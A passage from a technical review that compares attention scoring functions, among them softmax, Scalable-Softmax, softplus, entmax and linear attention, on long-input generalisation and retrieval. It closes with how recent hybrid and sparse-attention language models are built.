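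In the main experiment, Nakanishi trained models of the same size on 419 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008. The difference was much larger on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens. The softmax model's loss rose noticeably, while the Scalable-Softmax model's loss stayed low up to about ten times the training length. After fine-tuning on question answering, the Scalable-Softmax model could also recall a seven-digit number from inputs about ten times longer than in training. The softmax model failed beyond short inputs, and in one 8,000-token example none of its attention heads gave the number more than a tiny share of their weight.

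Small changes to the formula affected results on long inputs more than the training loss. Fixing $c$ at 1 barely changed the loss but reduced recall accuracy. Adding a learned constant to the multiplier gave the lowest training loss but worse results on long inputs. The constant lets a head sharpen its weights on short inputs without relying on the term that grows with length. Switching an ordinary softmax model to Scalable-Softmax after training, or for the last eighth of it, gave only part of the improvement in recall.

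### Sigmoid, ReLU and softplus on longer text

Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, compared many scoring functions in the same language model. It had 124 million parameters and used rotary position encoding, and they trained it on about 10 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 1,024. Their own method, Length Scaled Softplus Attention (LSSA), replaces the exponential with softplus, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones:

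$$a_{ij} = \frac{\text{softplus}(\ln d \cdot \ln N \cdot \cos_{ij})}{\sum_l \text{softplus}(\ln d \cdot \ln N \cdot \cos_{il})}$$

Here $\cos_{ij}$ is the dot product of the query and key, each rescaled to length one, $d$ is the size of the head, and $N$ is the number of tokens the query can attend to. The factor $\ln N$ has the same role as in Scalable-Softmax.

An optional second step sharpens the weights:

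$$b_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ N a_{ij} - 1)^p}{\sum_l \max(0,\ N a_{il} - 1)^p}$$

The average weight is $1/N$, so this step removes every token whose weight is average or lower and raises what remains of the other weights to the power $p$. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0 after the subtraction. With $p = 3$, the final weights are 0.964, 0.036, 0 and 0.

The table gives the validation loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. A loss of 3.19 corresponds to a perplexity of 24, and a loss of 6.28 to a perplexity of 534.

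| Scoring function | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.19 | 4.17 | 5.45 | 6.28 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 3.17 | 4.09 | 5.46 | 6.44 |
| Sigmoid, bias −ln L | 3.19 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 14.50 |
| Sigmoid, bias −ln N | 3.19 | 6.58 | 8.47 | 9.59 |
| Sigmoid, bias −ln N, normalised | 3.18 | 4.35 | 5.55 | 6.18 |
| ReLU, version of Wortsman and colleagues | 3.21 | 6.27 | 8.50 | 10.35 |
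| ReLU, version of Shen and colleagues | 3.22 | 6.56 | 8.91 | 10.73 |
| ReLU, normalised | 3.20 | 4.52 | 5.69 | 6.46 |
| LSSA | 3.19 | 4.13 | 5.30 | 5.94 |
| Normalised sigmoid, sharpened with p = 15 | 3.22 | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.86 |
| LSSA, sharpened with p = 15 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.32 |

At the training length, all these functions perform almost equally well. At twice that length, sigmoid and ReLU without normalisation are far worse than the rest. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The original sigmoid model's loss is higher than this at 4,000 tokens, and the two unnormalised ReLU models are close to it at 8,000.

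At 8,000 tokens, matching sigmoid's bias to the number of visible tokens lowered the loss from 14.50 to 9.59, still far above softmax's 6.28. Restoring normalisation as well, by dividing the weights by their total, lowered it to 6.18, slightly below softmax. The bias keeps the total near one only when the scores are near zero, so in a trained model the total can still drift as tokens are added. Veličković and colleagues had suggested unnormalised attention, including sigmoid, as a possible way to avoid dispersion. Their lemma does not apply to unnormalised sigmoid, but in this comparison it did much worse than softmax because later layers received outputs of a size that had not occurred in training.

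The comparison may understate sigmoid's performance, however. The larger sigmoid language models of Ramapuram and colleagues used a position penalty that grows with distance. Unlike rotary encoding, this penalty can make the total weight level off as the input grows.

Normalisation alone only brought sigmoid and ReLU back to softmax's level, and even LSSA's loss nearly doubled by 8,000 tokens. Sharpening made the largest difference. For example, suppose a head with $d = 64$ finds one perfect match among 1,024 tokens, and the other keys are all at right angles to the query. LSSA gives the match a score of 28.8 but a weight of only 0.039, because softplus is 0.69 at zero and the scores of the other 1,023 tokens add up. Sharpening then removes all of those tokens, because each has slightly less than the average weight, and the match gets a weight of 1. With 8,192 tokens, the match's weight before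 sharpening falls to 0.007, but its final weight is still 1.

A softmax model trained with the same sharpening had a loss of 5.39 even at 1,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues explain that the derivative of a softmax weight falls exponentially as the top score rises, while the derivative under LSSA falls only with the square of the score. In their design, removed tokens can still receive a training signal because they affect the total in the first step. But when only one token remains, its weight is 1 whatever the scores are, so the signal disappears.

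A model can have a nearly constant loss without using the whole input. One that used only the latest 1,000 tokens would have a loss of about 3.19 at every length. Sharpened LSSA does slightly worse than that at 8,000 tokens, so the extra text gives it no net benefit. When Gao and colleagues hid a number in the text, the model found it in 86% of cases at 1,000 tokens, 34% at 2,000 and 3% at 8,000. Raising $p$ with the length lowered the loss at 16,000 tokens from 3.45 to 3.31 but did not prevent the decline in retrieval.

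The best $p$ also seems to depend on the training length. Gao and colleagues suggest starting at about 13 for 1,024 tokens and 25 for 4,096. Their unoptimised code takes about twice as long per training step as ordinary attention.

### Sparse weights with a length-dependent scale

Vasylenko and colleagues combine a changing scale with entmax, which gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. They multiply the scores by

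$$\delta + \beta (\ln L)^\gamma$$

and then apply entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$. In most of their experiments, $\delta$ is 1, and each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the vector of the token making the query. A positive $\gamma$ sharpens the weights as the input grows, and a negative one lets the multiplier shrink.

Entmax sometimes needs a smaller multiplier on long inputs because it can become too selective. If scores are independent and normally distributed, their range grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln L}$, so the highest scores rise further above typical ones and entmax gives more tokens zero weight. With $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the multiplier shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln L}$, which cancels this growth.

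They tested the method on finding the largest item in a set, again training on sets of at most 16 items. For this task they set $\gamma$ by hand.

| Scoring function | 16 items | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, usual scaling | 99.2% | 86.7% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.0004 | 99.2% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.4% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.4% | 89.9% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
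| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| Scaled entmax, γ = 1 | 99.5% | 93.1% | 76.2% | 44.5% |
| Scaled entmax, γ = 3 | 99.6% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

A very low fixed temperature gave softmax almost all the benefit of Scalable-Softmax here. Larger query and key matrices could produce the same scores at the usual temperature, but ordinary training apparently doesn't make them large enough. The shrinking gap between the largest values may explain why $\gamma = 3$ helps. From 16 to 4,096 items, the average gap shrinks about 240-fold if the values are evenly spread, while $\ln L$ only triples and its cube grows 27-fold.

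The other tests use small models trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens. In each model, half the attention heads have a distance penalty and the other half have no position encoding. In the recall task, the input lists keys and values of two tokens each, and the model must return the values for four of the keys. The other tasks include copying a sequence and reversing it. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

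| Scoring function | Recall, 16K tokens | Recall, 65K | Copy, 4,096 | Reverse, 128 | Reverse, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax with the adaptive scale | 85.2% | 21.7% | 72.8% | 62.4% | 0% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 86.0% | 28.5% |
| Scaled entmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 86.6% | 99.8% | 96.4% |

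The adaptive scale and exact zeros together reached 95.3% on recall at 65,000 tokens, about 1,000 times the training length, though neither was enough alone. On copying, Scalable-Softmax did best and plain entmax failed completely. The scaled entmax heads learned negative values of $\gamma$ on that task, which spread their weights more widely.

These figures probably overstate the accuracy of all the methods. Vasylenko and colleagues report the best of several training runs, and where possible they chose the version of each model that did best at eight times the training length, so results up to that length do not come from entirely unseen conditions. Plain entmax also has the same five consecutive accuracies for copying and reversing, although the tasks and lengths differ, so one of the two sets is probably a transcription error.

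They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, perplexity on scientific papers from arXiv was 12.71 for softmax, 12.31 for Scalable-Softmax, 10.07 for entmax and 10.01 for scaled entmax. The two entmax models had almost equal perplexity, but plain entmax found a number hidden in simple repeated text of the same length in 1.2% of cases, and scaled entmax in 97.4%. As with LSSA, average loss on long text was a poor predictor of retrieval.

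### Linear attention at unseen distances

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (July 2026), Singh, Mishra and Raut tested whether an attention head's ability to handle longer inputs depends on softmax. They trained single-head models to copy the token two places before the last one. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 20. The control model used the raw score divided by the number of tokens instead of softmax, and kept the same rotary encoding.

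| Scoring function | Head size | 16 tokens | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 16 | 100% | 64% | 41% |
| Softmax | 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear | 16 | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Linear | 64 | 96% | 9% | 7% |

Guessing would give 5%, so the larger linear model solved the task at the training length and lost almost all its accuracy beyond it.

Rotary encoding rotates each pair of entries in the query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, and each pair has its own speed $\theta_m$. The score then depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance $\delta$ between them, but not on their absolute positions. Averaged over content, it is a sum of waves:

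$$f(\delta) = \sum_m A_m \cos(\delta\, \theta_m + \psi_m)$$

A head of size 64 has 32 waves, each with an adjustable height $A_m$ and shift $\psi_m$. Training sequences of up to 16 tokens contain only 16 distances, so many combinations of heights and shifts fit them equally well. According to Singh and colleagues, training a linear head selects a combination with small parameters, and the resulting scores at unseen distances are generally far from zero. This is harmful because a linear head uses the scores directly as weights, so it can copy one token cleanly only if the scores at all other distances are near zero.

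With softmax, the right distance only has to score higher than the others. In the trained softmax models, the average query and key lined up so that the waves all peaked at the correct distance. The waves move at different speeds, so they didn't all peak together at any other distance tested. The head therefore selected the correct distance at every length.

Its weight on that token still declined as inputs grew longer, as expected from dispersion. For a head of size 64 and an input of $L$ tokens, the weight was close to $1/(1.06 + 0.0067(L - 1))$, which gives 0.73 at 48 tokens. If the formula continued to hold, the weight would be 0.13 at 1,000 tokens.

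Singh and colleagues conclude that normalisation is essential, but their control also removes the exponential. Testing a linear head with positive features and a denominator would help to separate the effects of normalisation and the exponential. They also note that an earlier linear model with a different relative position encoding generalised to longer inputs, so the failure depends on combining linear attention with a flexible rotary encoding.

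*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) draws a similar distinction between the solutions a head can represent and the one that training finds. With sinusoidal position encodings, a rule for copying from a fixed distance can work at every length, but fitting the training lengths doesn't select it. For tasks such as reversal, where the required distance changes with input length, the paper proves that no rule based only on distance keeps working as inputs get longer.

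### Separating the scoring function from position encoding

Position encoding can make a model fail on long inputs even when the scoring function doesn't change. Singh and colleagues kept softmax but replaced rotary encoding with a learned vector for each position. Training never fitted the vectors for positions beyond 16 to the task, and accuracy at unseen lengths fell to 10% or less.

Vasylenko and colleagues varied both components. This table gives their results on the recall task.

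| Position encoding | Softmax, 128 tokens | Scaled entmax, 128 | Softmax, 16K | Scaled entmax, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 3.1% | 66.9% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 30.6% | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance penalty in half the heads | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | 99.0% |

Changing the position encoding helped softmax far more than changing the scoring function helped the rotary model. The best encoding also depends on the task. On sorting, softmax with a distance penalty in half its heads scored 0% at twice the training length, while softmax with no position encoding scored 97.6%. Comparing scaled entmax's 100% with only the 0% score would greatly exaggerate the effect of the scoring function.

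The weighting function and the distance penalty can also interact. With a distance penalty in every head, recall at 1,024 tokens was 98.0% for softmax and 44.7% for entmax. The penalty lowers the scores of distant tokens. Softmax still gives these tokens a small weight, but entmax gives tokens with low enough scores a weight of exactly zero, so each entmax head has a maximum range. By the formula of Vasylenko and colleagues, an entmax head with $\alpha = 1.5$ can't reach more than 65 tokens back if the scores before the penalty differ by at most 6 and the penalty is 0.125 per token.

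Altabaa and colleagues compared nine position encodings with softmax on 57 combinations of task and mask. The only alternative to softmax they tested was uniform averaging, so most of the comparison varies only the position encoding. They scored each design by the best of its five training runs, so the results don't measure how reliably it learns.

Gao and colleagues and Nakanishi each used the same position encoding for all the scoring functions they compared, but they reached different conclusions about Scalable-Softmax. Gao and colleagues left rotary encoding unchanged and found Scalable-Softmax slightly worse than softmax at 8,000 tokens. Before the long tests, Nakanishi slowed the rotations in every model by raising the encoding's base from 10,000 to 500,000, without further training. This keeps more of the angles at long distances within the range seen in training, but it made the softmax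 model worse on short inputs. Part of Scalable-Softmax's advantage in those tests may therefore come from being less affected by this change. A larger multiplier also helps only if the right token still has the highest score, which may not happen when the encoding is used outside its training range.

Adapting the position encoding also helped LSSA with sharpening. Gao and colleagues compressed the positions of longer inputs into the range used in training, then continued training for 2,000 steps at each length. Retrieval of the hidden number rose from 34% to 83% at 2,000 tokens and from 3% to 21% at 8,000, although the extra training on long inputs may account for some of the gain.

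## Tests on finding one relevant token

Softmax should have its clearest advantage when a head has to find a single token, because steep weights help and saturation does no harm. A simple mathematical version of this task gives exact errors for several scoring functions. Retrieval tests on language models show how far the same pattern holds in practice.

### Single-location regression

Duranthon and colleagues used a task called single-location regression to show why attention that weights tokens with an odd function, such as tanh, can be slow to start learning. One of $L$ tokens, at a random position, determines the answer. The tokens are vectors of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Two hidden directions stay the same for all inputs. A token's component along the first direction, called its projection, is a clue to whether the token is relevant. Its component along the second direction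 is its candidate answer, and only the relevant token's candidate is correct.

The clue comes in two versions. In the shifted-token version, projections average 0 for irrelevant tokens and $\sqrt{\nu}$ for the relevant token, where $\nu$ is the signal strength. In the largest-projection version, the relevant token is the one with the largest projection.

The head learns one key vector for the scores and one value vector for the values. Always answering zero gives a mean squared error of 1.

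### Why softmax reaches the lowest possible error

Suppose someone knows both hidden directions but not which token is relevant. To minimise the squared error, they should average the candidate answers, weighting each by the probability that its token is relevant.

In the shifted-token version, a projection of $x$ is $e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,x - \nu/2}$ times as likely for the relevant token as for an irrelevant one. This is the ratio of two normal distributions, one centred on $\sqrt{\nu}$ and one on 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token $i$ is relevant is

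$$P_i = \frac{e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,x_i}}{\sum_l e^{\sqrt{\nu}\,x_l}}$$

because the factor $e^{-\nu/2}$ cancels. This is softmax with scores of $\sqrt{\nu}\,x_i$. With $\nu = 4$ and projections of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the scores are 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A softmax head that has learned the two directions and the right scale therefore computes the best possible answer.

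Its error is still above zero when the clues are ambiguous. With 10 tokens and $\nu = 10$, an irrelevant token sometimes has the largest projection by chance, so the lowest possible error is roughly 0.1.

In the largest-projection version, the clue is never ambiguous. As the key vector gets longer, softmax saturates, as this task requires. It puts nearly all the weight on the token with the largest projection, and the error falls to zero.

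### How much linear attention loses

Duranthon and colleagues compare softmax with the weight $1 + s$. In the shifted-token version, they prove that its lowest error is

$$1 - \frac{L + \nu(L-1)}{L^2 + \nu(L-1)}$$

This is the minimum when the key and value vectors don't mix the two hidden directions. Training from a random start tends to lead to this case. With $L = 10$ and $\nu = 10$, the error is $1 - 100/190$, or about 0.47.

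A straight line can't raise the relevant token's weight without also making the other weights more variable. At the minimum in this example, the relevant token gets an average weight of 0.53, and each irrelevant token gets a positive or negative weight with a typical size of 0.16. Together, the nine irrelevant tokens add noise of about 0.48, almost as large as the relevant token's average weight.

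As the signal strength $\nu$ grows, linear attention's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\nu$, while softmax's shrinks exponentially. At $\nu = 100$, again with 10 tokens, the error is 0.09 for linear attention and less than a billionth for softmax.

In the largest-projection version, linear attention's lowest error is

$$1 - \frac{1 + f(L)^2}{L}$$

where $f(L)$ is the average of the largest of $L$ normal random numbers. This average grows very slowly, from 1.54 for 10 tokens to 2.51 for 100. The error is therefore 0.66 at 10 tokens and 0.93 at 100, close to what the head would get by always answering zero.

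### Separating normalisation from the exponential

Normalisation has a separate benefit when the clue carries no information ($\nu = 0$) and the length varies. The best answer is then the average of the candidates, so each weight should be $1/L$. Softmax produces this by giving all tokens the same score. Linear attention has to use the same weight for every length. If inputs have one, two or three tokens equally often, the lowest errors are 0.39 for softmax and 0.50 for linear attention. If every input has two tokens, both have an error of 0.50.

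The same approach shows how much a pointwise function could gain from a better shape. In the largest-projection version, we can put an arbitrary function $h$ of the projection into the error formula and minimise it. The best choice is

$$h(x) = \Phi(x)^{L-1}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal random number is below $x$. This weight is the probability that all the other tokens have smaller projections. It gives an error of $(L-1)/(2L-1)$, which no pointwise function can beat.

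| Tokens | Linear attention | Best pointwise function | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |

On long inputs, a steep pointwise function can remove about half of linear attention's error, but removing the rest requires comparing tokens. A projection of 2 may be the largest in one input and the second largest in another, and a pointwise function must give it the same weight in both.

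Duranthon and colleagues tested two alternatives by minimising the error numerically. The first was the S-shaped function erf plus 1, applied pointwise with a learned bias, and the second was softplus followed by normalisation. Both had errors between those of linear attention and softmax. Varying the length hurt erf but not normalised softplus.

Normalised softplus fell further behind softmax as inputs got longer, because it grows too slowly to outweigh many irrelevant tokens. Suppose the two largest projections are 2 and 1. Lengthening the key can bring the top token's softmax weight as close to 1 as needed, but its softplus weight cannot exceed 2/3, because softplus is nearly a straight line at high scores. Softmax's advantage therefore comes from normalisation and steep growth together.

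### What the optimality result depends on

The exponential is optimal here because the projections are normally distributed. For other distributions, the best weights would still sum to one, but a different function would replace the exponential. Suppose the projections follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, and the relevant token's projection is shifted by 3. A projection of 3 is then 10 times as likely for the relevant token as for an irrelevant one, but a projection of 70 is only 1.09 times as likely. The best head would give a token with a projection of 70 little more weight than a typical token, whereas softmax would give it almost all the weight. So the result doesn't contradict the failures on outliers in the number tasks.

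The head also has no learned query, since its target is the same in every input. The test therefore leaves out the main weakness of linear attention with feature maps, which is that a few features can't represent many queries with different targets. The errors above are for the weight $1 + s$, and a good feature map could do much better on this task.

The exact results assume unlimited training data. For limited data, Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is standard but not rigorous. Its predictions closely matched their simulations. Softmax was no longer optimal but had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested, all with three tokens. They also found a range of dataset sizes in which the data contain enough information for a much better answer than the best known fast algorithms can find. This range widens as inputs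 get longer.

### Several heads

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) show in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* that ordinary softmax can stop being optimal when a layer has more than one head. In their task, the direction that marks the relevant token varies between inputs. The model averages the outputs of its heads and must return the relevant token itself.

Suppose the mark points one way in half the inputs and the opposite way in the other half, and each of two heads detects one direction. If the signal is strong, the matching head gives the right token all its weight. The other head's weights must also sum to one, so its weight falls on an irrelevant token. Averaging the heads gives half the right token and half noise, so the error is 0.5 however strong the signal is. Sagitova and colleagues prove that when marks come in such opposite pairs, no choice of keys brings softmax's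 error close to zero. Giving each head a learned output weight doesn't help, because that weight is the same for every input.

Two modified versions of softmax let a head give every token a weight near zero. Softmax-1 adds a learned constant to the denominator, so a head's weights sum to nearly zero when all its scores are low. The error of softmax-1 approaches zero as the signal gets stronger. Bayes-softmax, which the paper introduces, divides each exponential by a total over all heads and tokens, so the head with the highest scores gets most of the weight. With one head for each possible mark, Bayes-softmax reaches the lowest possible error.

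Both versions also beat softmax when the marks were images of handwritten digits. Each head of the Bayes-softmax model learned a recognisable digit, while the softmax model's heads learned mixtures. However, the model has a single layer and no token that could serve as an attention sink for an idle head. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads do almost no harm in some other tasks, such as fitting linear rules from examples.

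### Associative recall

Language models perform a similar lookup whenever they reuse something from earlier in the text. If an article has mentioned "Tim Rice", a model that sees "Tim" again should predict "Rice". This ability is called associative recall.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much finding one relevant token matters in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models, some with softmax attention and others with gated convolutions, which mix tokens using filters that stay fixed after training. They separated the tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap between the two kinds of model. A softmax model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.16 on these tokens, compared with 5.00 for Hyena, a slightly larger convolutional model. On all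 other tokens, Hyena was marginally better (12.28 against 12.45).

A softmax model with 70 million parameters predicted the repeated pairs better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

Earlier artificial tests had missed this weakness because they included only one query per input. Arora and colleagues proposed multi-query associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then answers queries about several of them. After "A 4 B 3 C 6", for instance, the queries A and C should return 4 and 6. Softmax models with vectors of 64 entries solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions needed vectors with at least as many entries as the input had tokens.

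The experiment shows that weights that depend on content are useful, but not that they need to come from softmax. Arora and colleagues prove that attention without softmax can also solve the task if every word in the vocabulary has its own dimension. Different keys are then at right angles, so every wrong match already scores exactly zero and no exponential is needed to suppress it. Real heads have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so their keys cannot all be at right angles.

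### A comparison up to 7 billion parameters

*Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested larger models, training four designs at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese. The softmax baseline followed Meta's LLaMA. The other three were TNL, a linear-attention model whose memory fades at a fixed rate; HGRN2, a recurrent model that adjusts the rate to the input; and cosFormer2, a linear-attention model with no fading.

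In the needle test, a model reads a long text with a question and its answer hidden in it, and then has to answer that question. The score gives more weight to longer texts. The table shows the results for the largest models.

| Model | Commonsense questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Needle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (softmax) | 56.7% | 15.2 | 59.7 |
| TNL | 58.6% | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| HGRN2 | 58.8% | 13.8 | 30.8 |
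| cosFormer2 | 57.9% | 13.5 | 23.6 |

The three linear designs were slightly better than softmax on ordinary language tasks but scored at most about half as high on the needle test. The gap was already present at 410 million parameters, where softmax scored 52.3 and the others between 4.8 and 14.2. Scores didn't rise steadily with size (TNL scored 28.0 with 1 billion parameters and 11.1 with 3 billion), so small differences between the linear designs mean little.

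Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to memory. A softmax head goes back over all the earlier tokens for each new query, which the researchers compare to rereading a book. A linear model has to use a fixed-size summary computed before the query arrives.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. None of the three linear designs uses the delta rule, and later experiments suggest that memory size was not the only problem.

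### Limited memory or limited training

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compared softmax with four newer designs, including DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), in models with about 340 million parameters each. The linear designs were again close to softmax on most words but worse on rare repeated pairs.

The gap was largest when a rare word reappeared at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding word. Softmax then gave the correct word 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the linear designs did. When the preceding word was different, softmax gave it at most 1.2 times as much. Softmax's strength seems to be matching an exact cue over a long distance.

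This also explains why some question-answering tests show little difference. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in documents with new ones, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. When given the original question, the softmax model produced the new answer in 16.4% of cases and the KDA model in 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%.

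To measure memory separately from language skills, they trained small models only on multi-query recall. A linear model could recall about one pair for every 32 entries in its state, and the number of parameters hardly mattered. Adjusted for a larger vocabulary, this rule predicts about 3,600 pairs for a state the size of one layer's in the language models. When trained on 4,096 pairs, a DeltaNet layer with a state of that size recalled 3,442, and a plain linear attention layer recalled 3,018.

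The language models used far less than this capacity. When a 2,048-token passage appeared twice in a row, softmax correctly predicted 95.4% of the tokens in the second copy and DeltaNet only 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did barely better than if it had never seen the first copy. After further training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% at that length with the same state size. But its accuracy on ordinary text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%, so the extra training isn't a practical remedy.

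Lindqvist and Orvieto got better results with a milder method, repeating some sentences within the training texts and giving extra weight to words that are easier to predict from distant context. The table shows KDA's average accuracy on needle tests of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens.

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that repeats the words before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.2% | 53.1% |
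| Recall methods in the last fifth of training | 39.3% | 66.8% |
| Recall methods throughout | 54.4% | 83.8% |

Using both methods throughout training raised KDA's perplexity by an average of 1.8 points on two language tests. Recall training also helped softmax models, so they keep their advantage when both kinds of model get it. But much of the gap in earlier comparisons probably reflects what ordinary training rewards. In this study's web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare repeated pair, so a model could lower its loss in many other ways first. Softmax models apparently learn exact lookups from this weak signal more easily than linear attention models do.

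### Hybrids of linear and softmax layers

Developers of large models have mostly avoided the problem by keeping some softmax layers. The linear layers do most of the processing with less compute, and the softmax layers can still look up any earlier token. Arora and colleagues had already found that adding three softmax layers to a convolutional model with about 350 million parameters lowered its perplexity from 11.01 to 8.59, below the 9.44 of a pure softmax model. Cerruti and colleagues found that hybrids had a lower loss than purely linear stacks.

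Moonshot AI tested this on a larger scale in 2025 with Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model. Three of every four layers use KDA, and the fourth uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. The company's report, *Kimi Linear*, compares the model with a pure MLA model and with a hybrid that uses Gated DeltaNet. On RULER, a set of retrieval and other long-input tasks, the scores at 128,000 tokens were 84.3 for Kimi Linear, 81.3 for pure MLA and 80.5 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. Kimi Linear also generated text up to six times as fast as pure MLA with a million tokens of context.

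The hybrid's three-point lead shows that replacing softmax in most layers need not lower the average retrieval score. The MLA layers could still search the whole input, so the result doesn't establish whether KDA could do the retrieval alone.

Simple needle tests no longer reveal much about such models. *DASC* (2026), which studies how to compress the state of linear layers, ran the unmodified Kimi Linear on RULER with 30 examples per task and length. The model scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on all eight needle tasks at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. It scored lowest, between 0.57 and 0.62, on questions that require combining facts from different passages. The test didn't include a softmax model, so we can't tell whether the linear layers caused these lower scores.

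### MiniMax's return to softmax

The company MiniMax found that its own hybrid models fell short at combining facts. Its earlier models, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, mixed softmax layers with Lightning Attention, a fast form of linear attention that Shen and colleagues also used for TNL and cosFormer2. For M2, released in October 2025, MiniMax went back to using only softmax. All 62 layers use it, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

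Sun, the head of pre-training for M2, explained the decision that month in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun writes that the hybrids had matched pure softmax models on the standard benchmarks of the time, but larger versions had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. The team then designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match softmax on them. They still didn't know whether those tests would predict performance at a larger scale, or whether the model had other hidden weaknesses.

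Several of the other reasons were practical. Linear attention was much more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, which large models use to save memory. Software for reusing the stored results of earlier prompts was also less mature. Sun gives no scores, so the size of the reasoning deficit is unknown. The linear layer was also an older kind without the delta rule, so the experience may not apply to KDA.

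VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that in May 2026 MiniMax previewed a sparse method for its next model, M3, in which each query attends to only part of the input. MiniMax did not return to linear attention for this model. According to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the company's diagram shows text generation 15.6 times as fast with a million tokens of context.

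### What the newest open-weight models use

Other developers have kept linear layers and scaled them up. Moonshot's K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi (2026) calls it the first open model of that size. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, almost the same ratio as in Kimi Linear. K3 uses no position encoding in any layer.

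K3.1 Pro, from November 4, 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers but changes the other 24 to DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which an indexer chooses the tokens that softmax weights. Each query in those 24 layers can attend to at most 2,048 earlier positions. GLM-5.3-Flash also combines KDA with MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention.

Alibaba's Qwen models use similar components. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 have Gated DeltaNet layers, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a sparse-attention indexer that works much like DeepSeek's (*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, 2026).

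The short list of candidates limits dispersion in the softmax layers. With a score spread of 5.69, the average in Gemma 2B, a head can give one token at most 0.13 of the weight among 2,048 tokens and 0.0003 among a million. With a spread of 14.78, the widest in that model, the limits are 0.999 and 0.72. If the indexer misses the relevant token, the model has to rely on what its other layers have kept.
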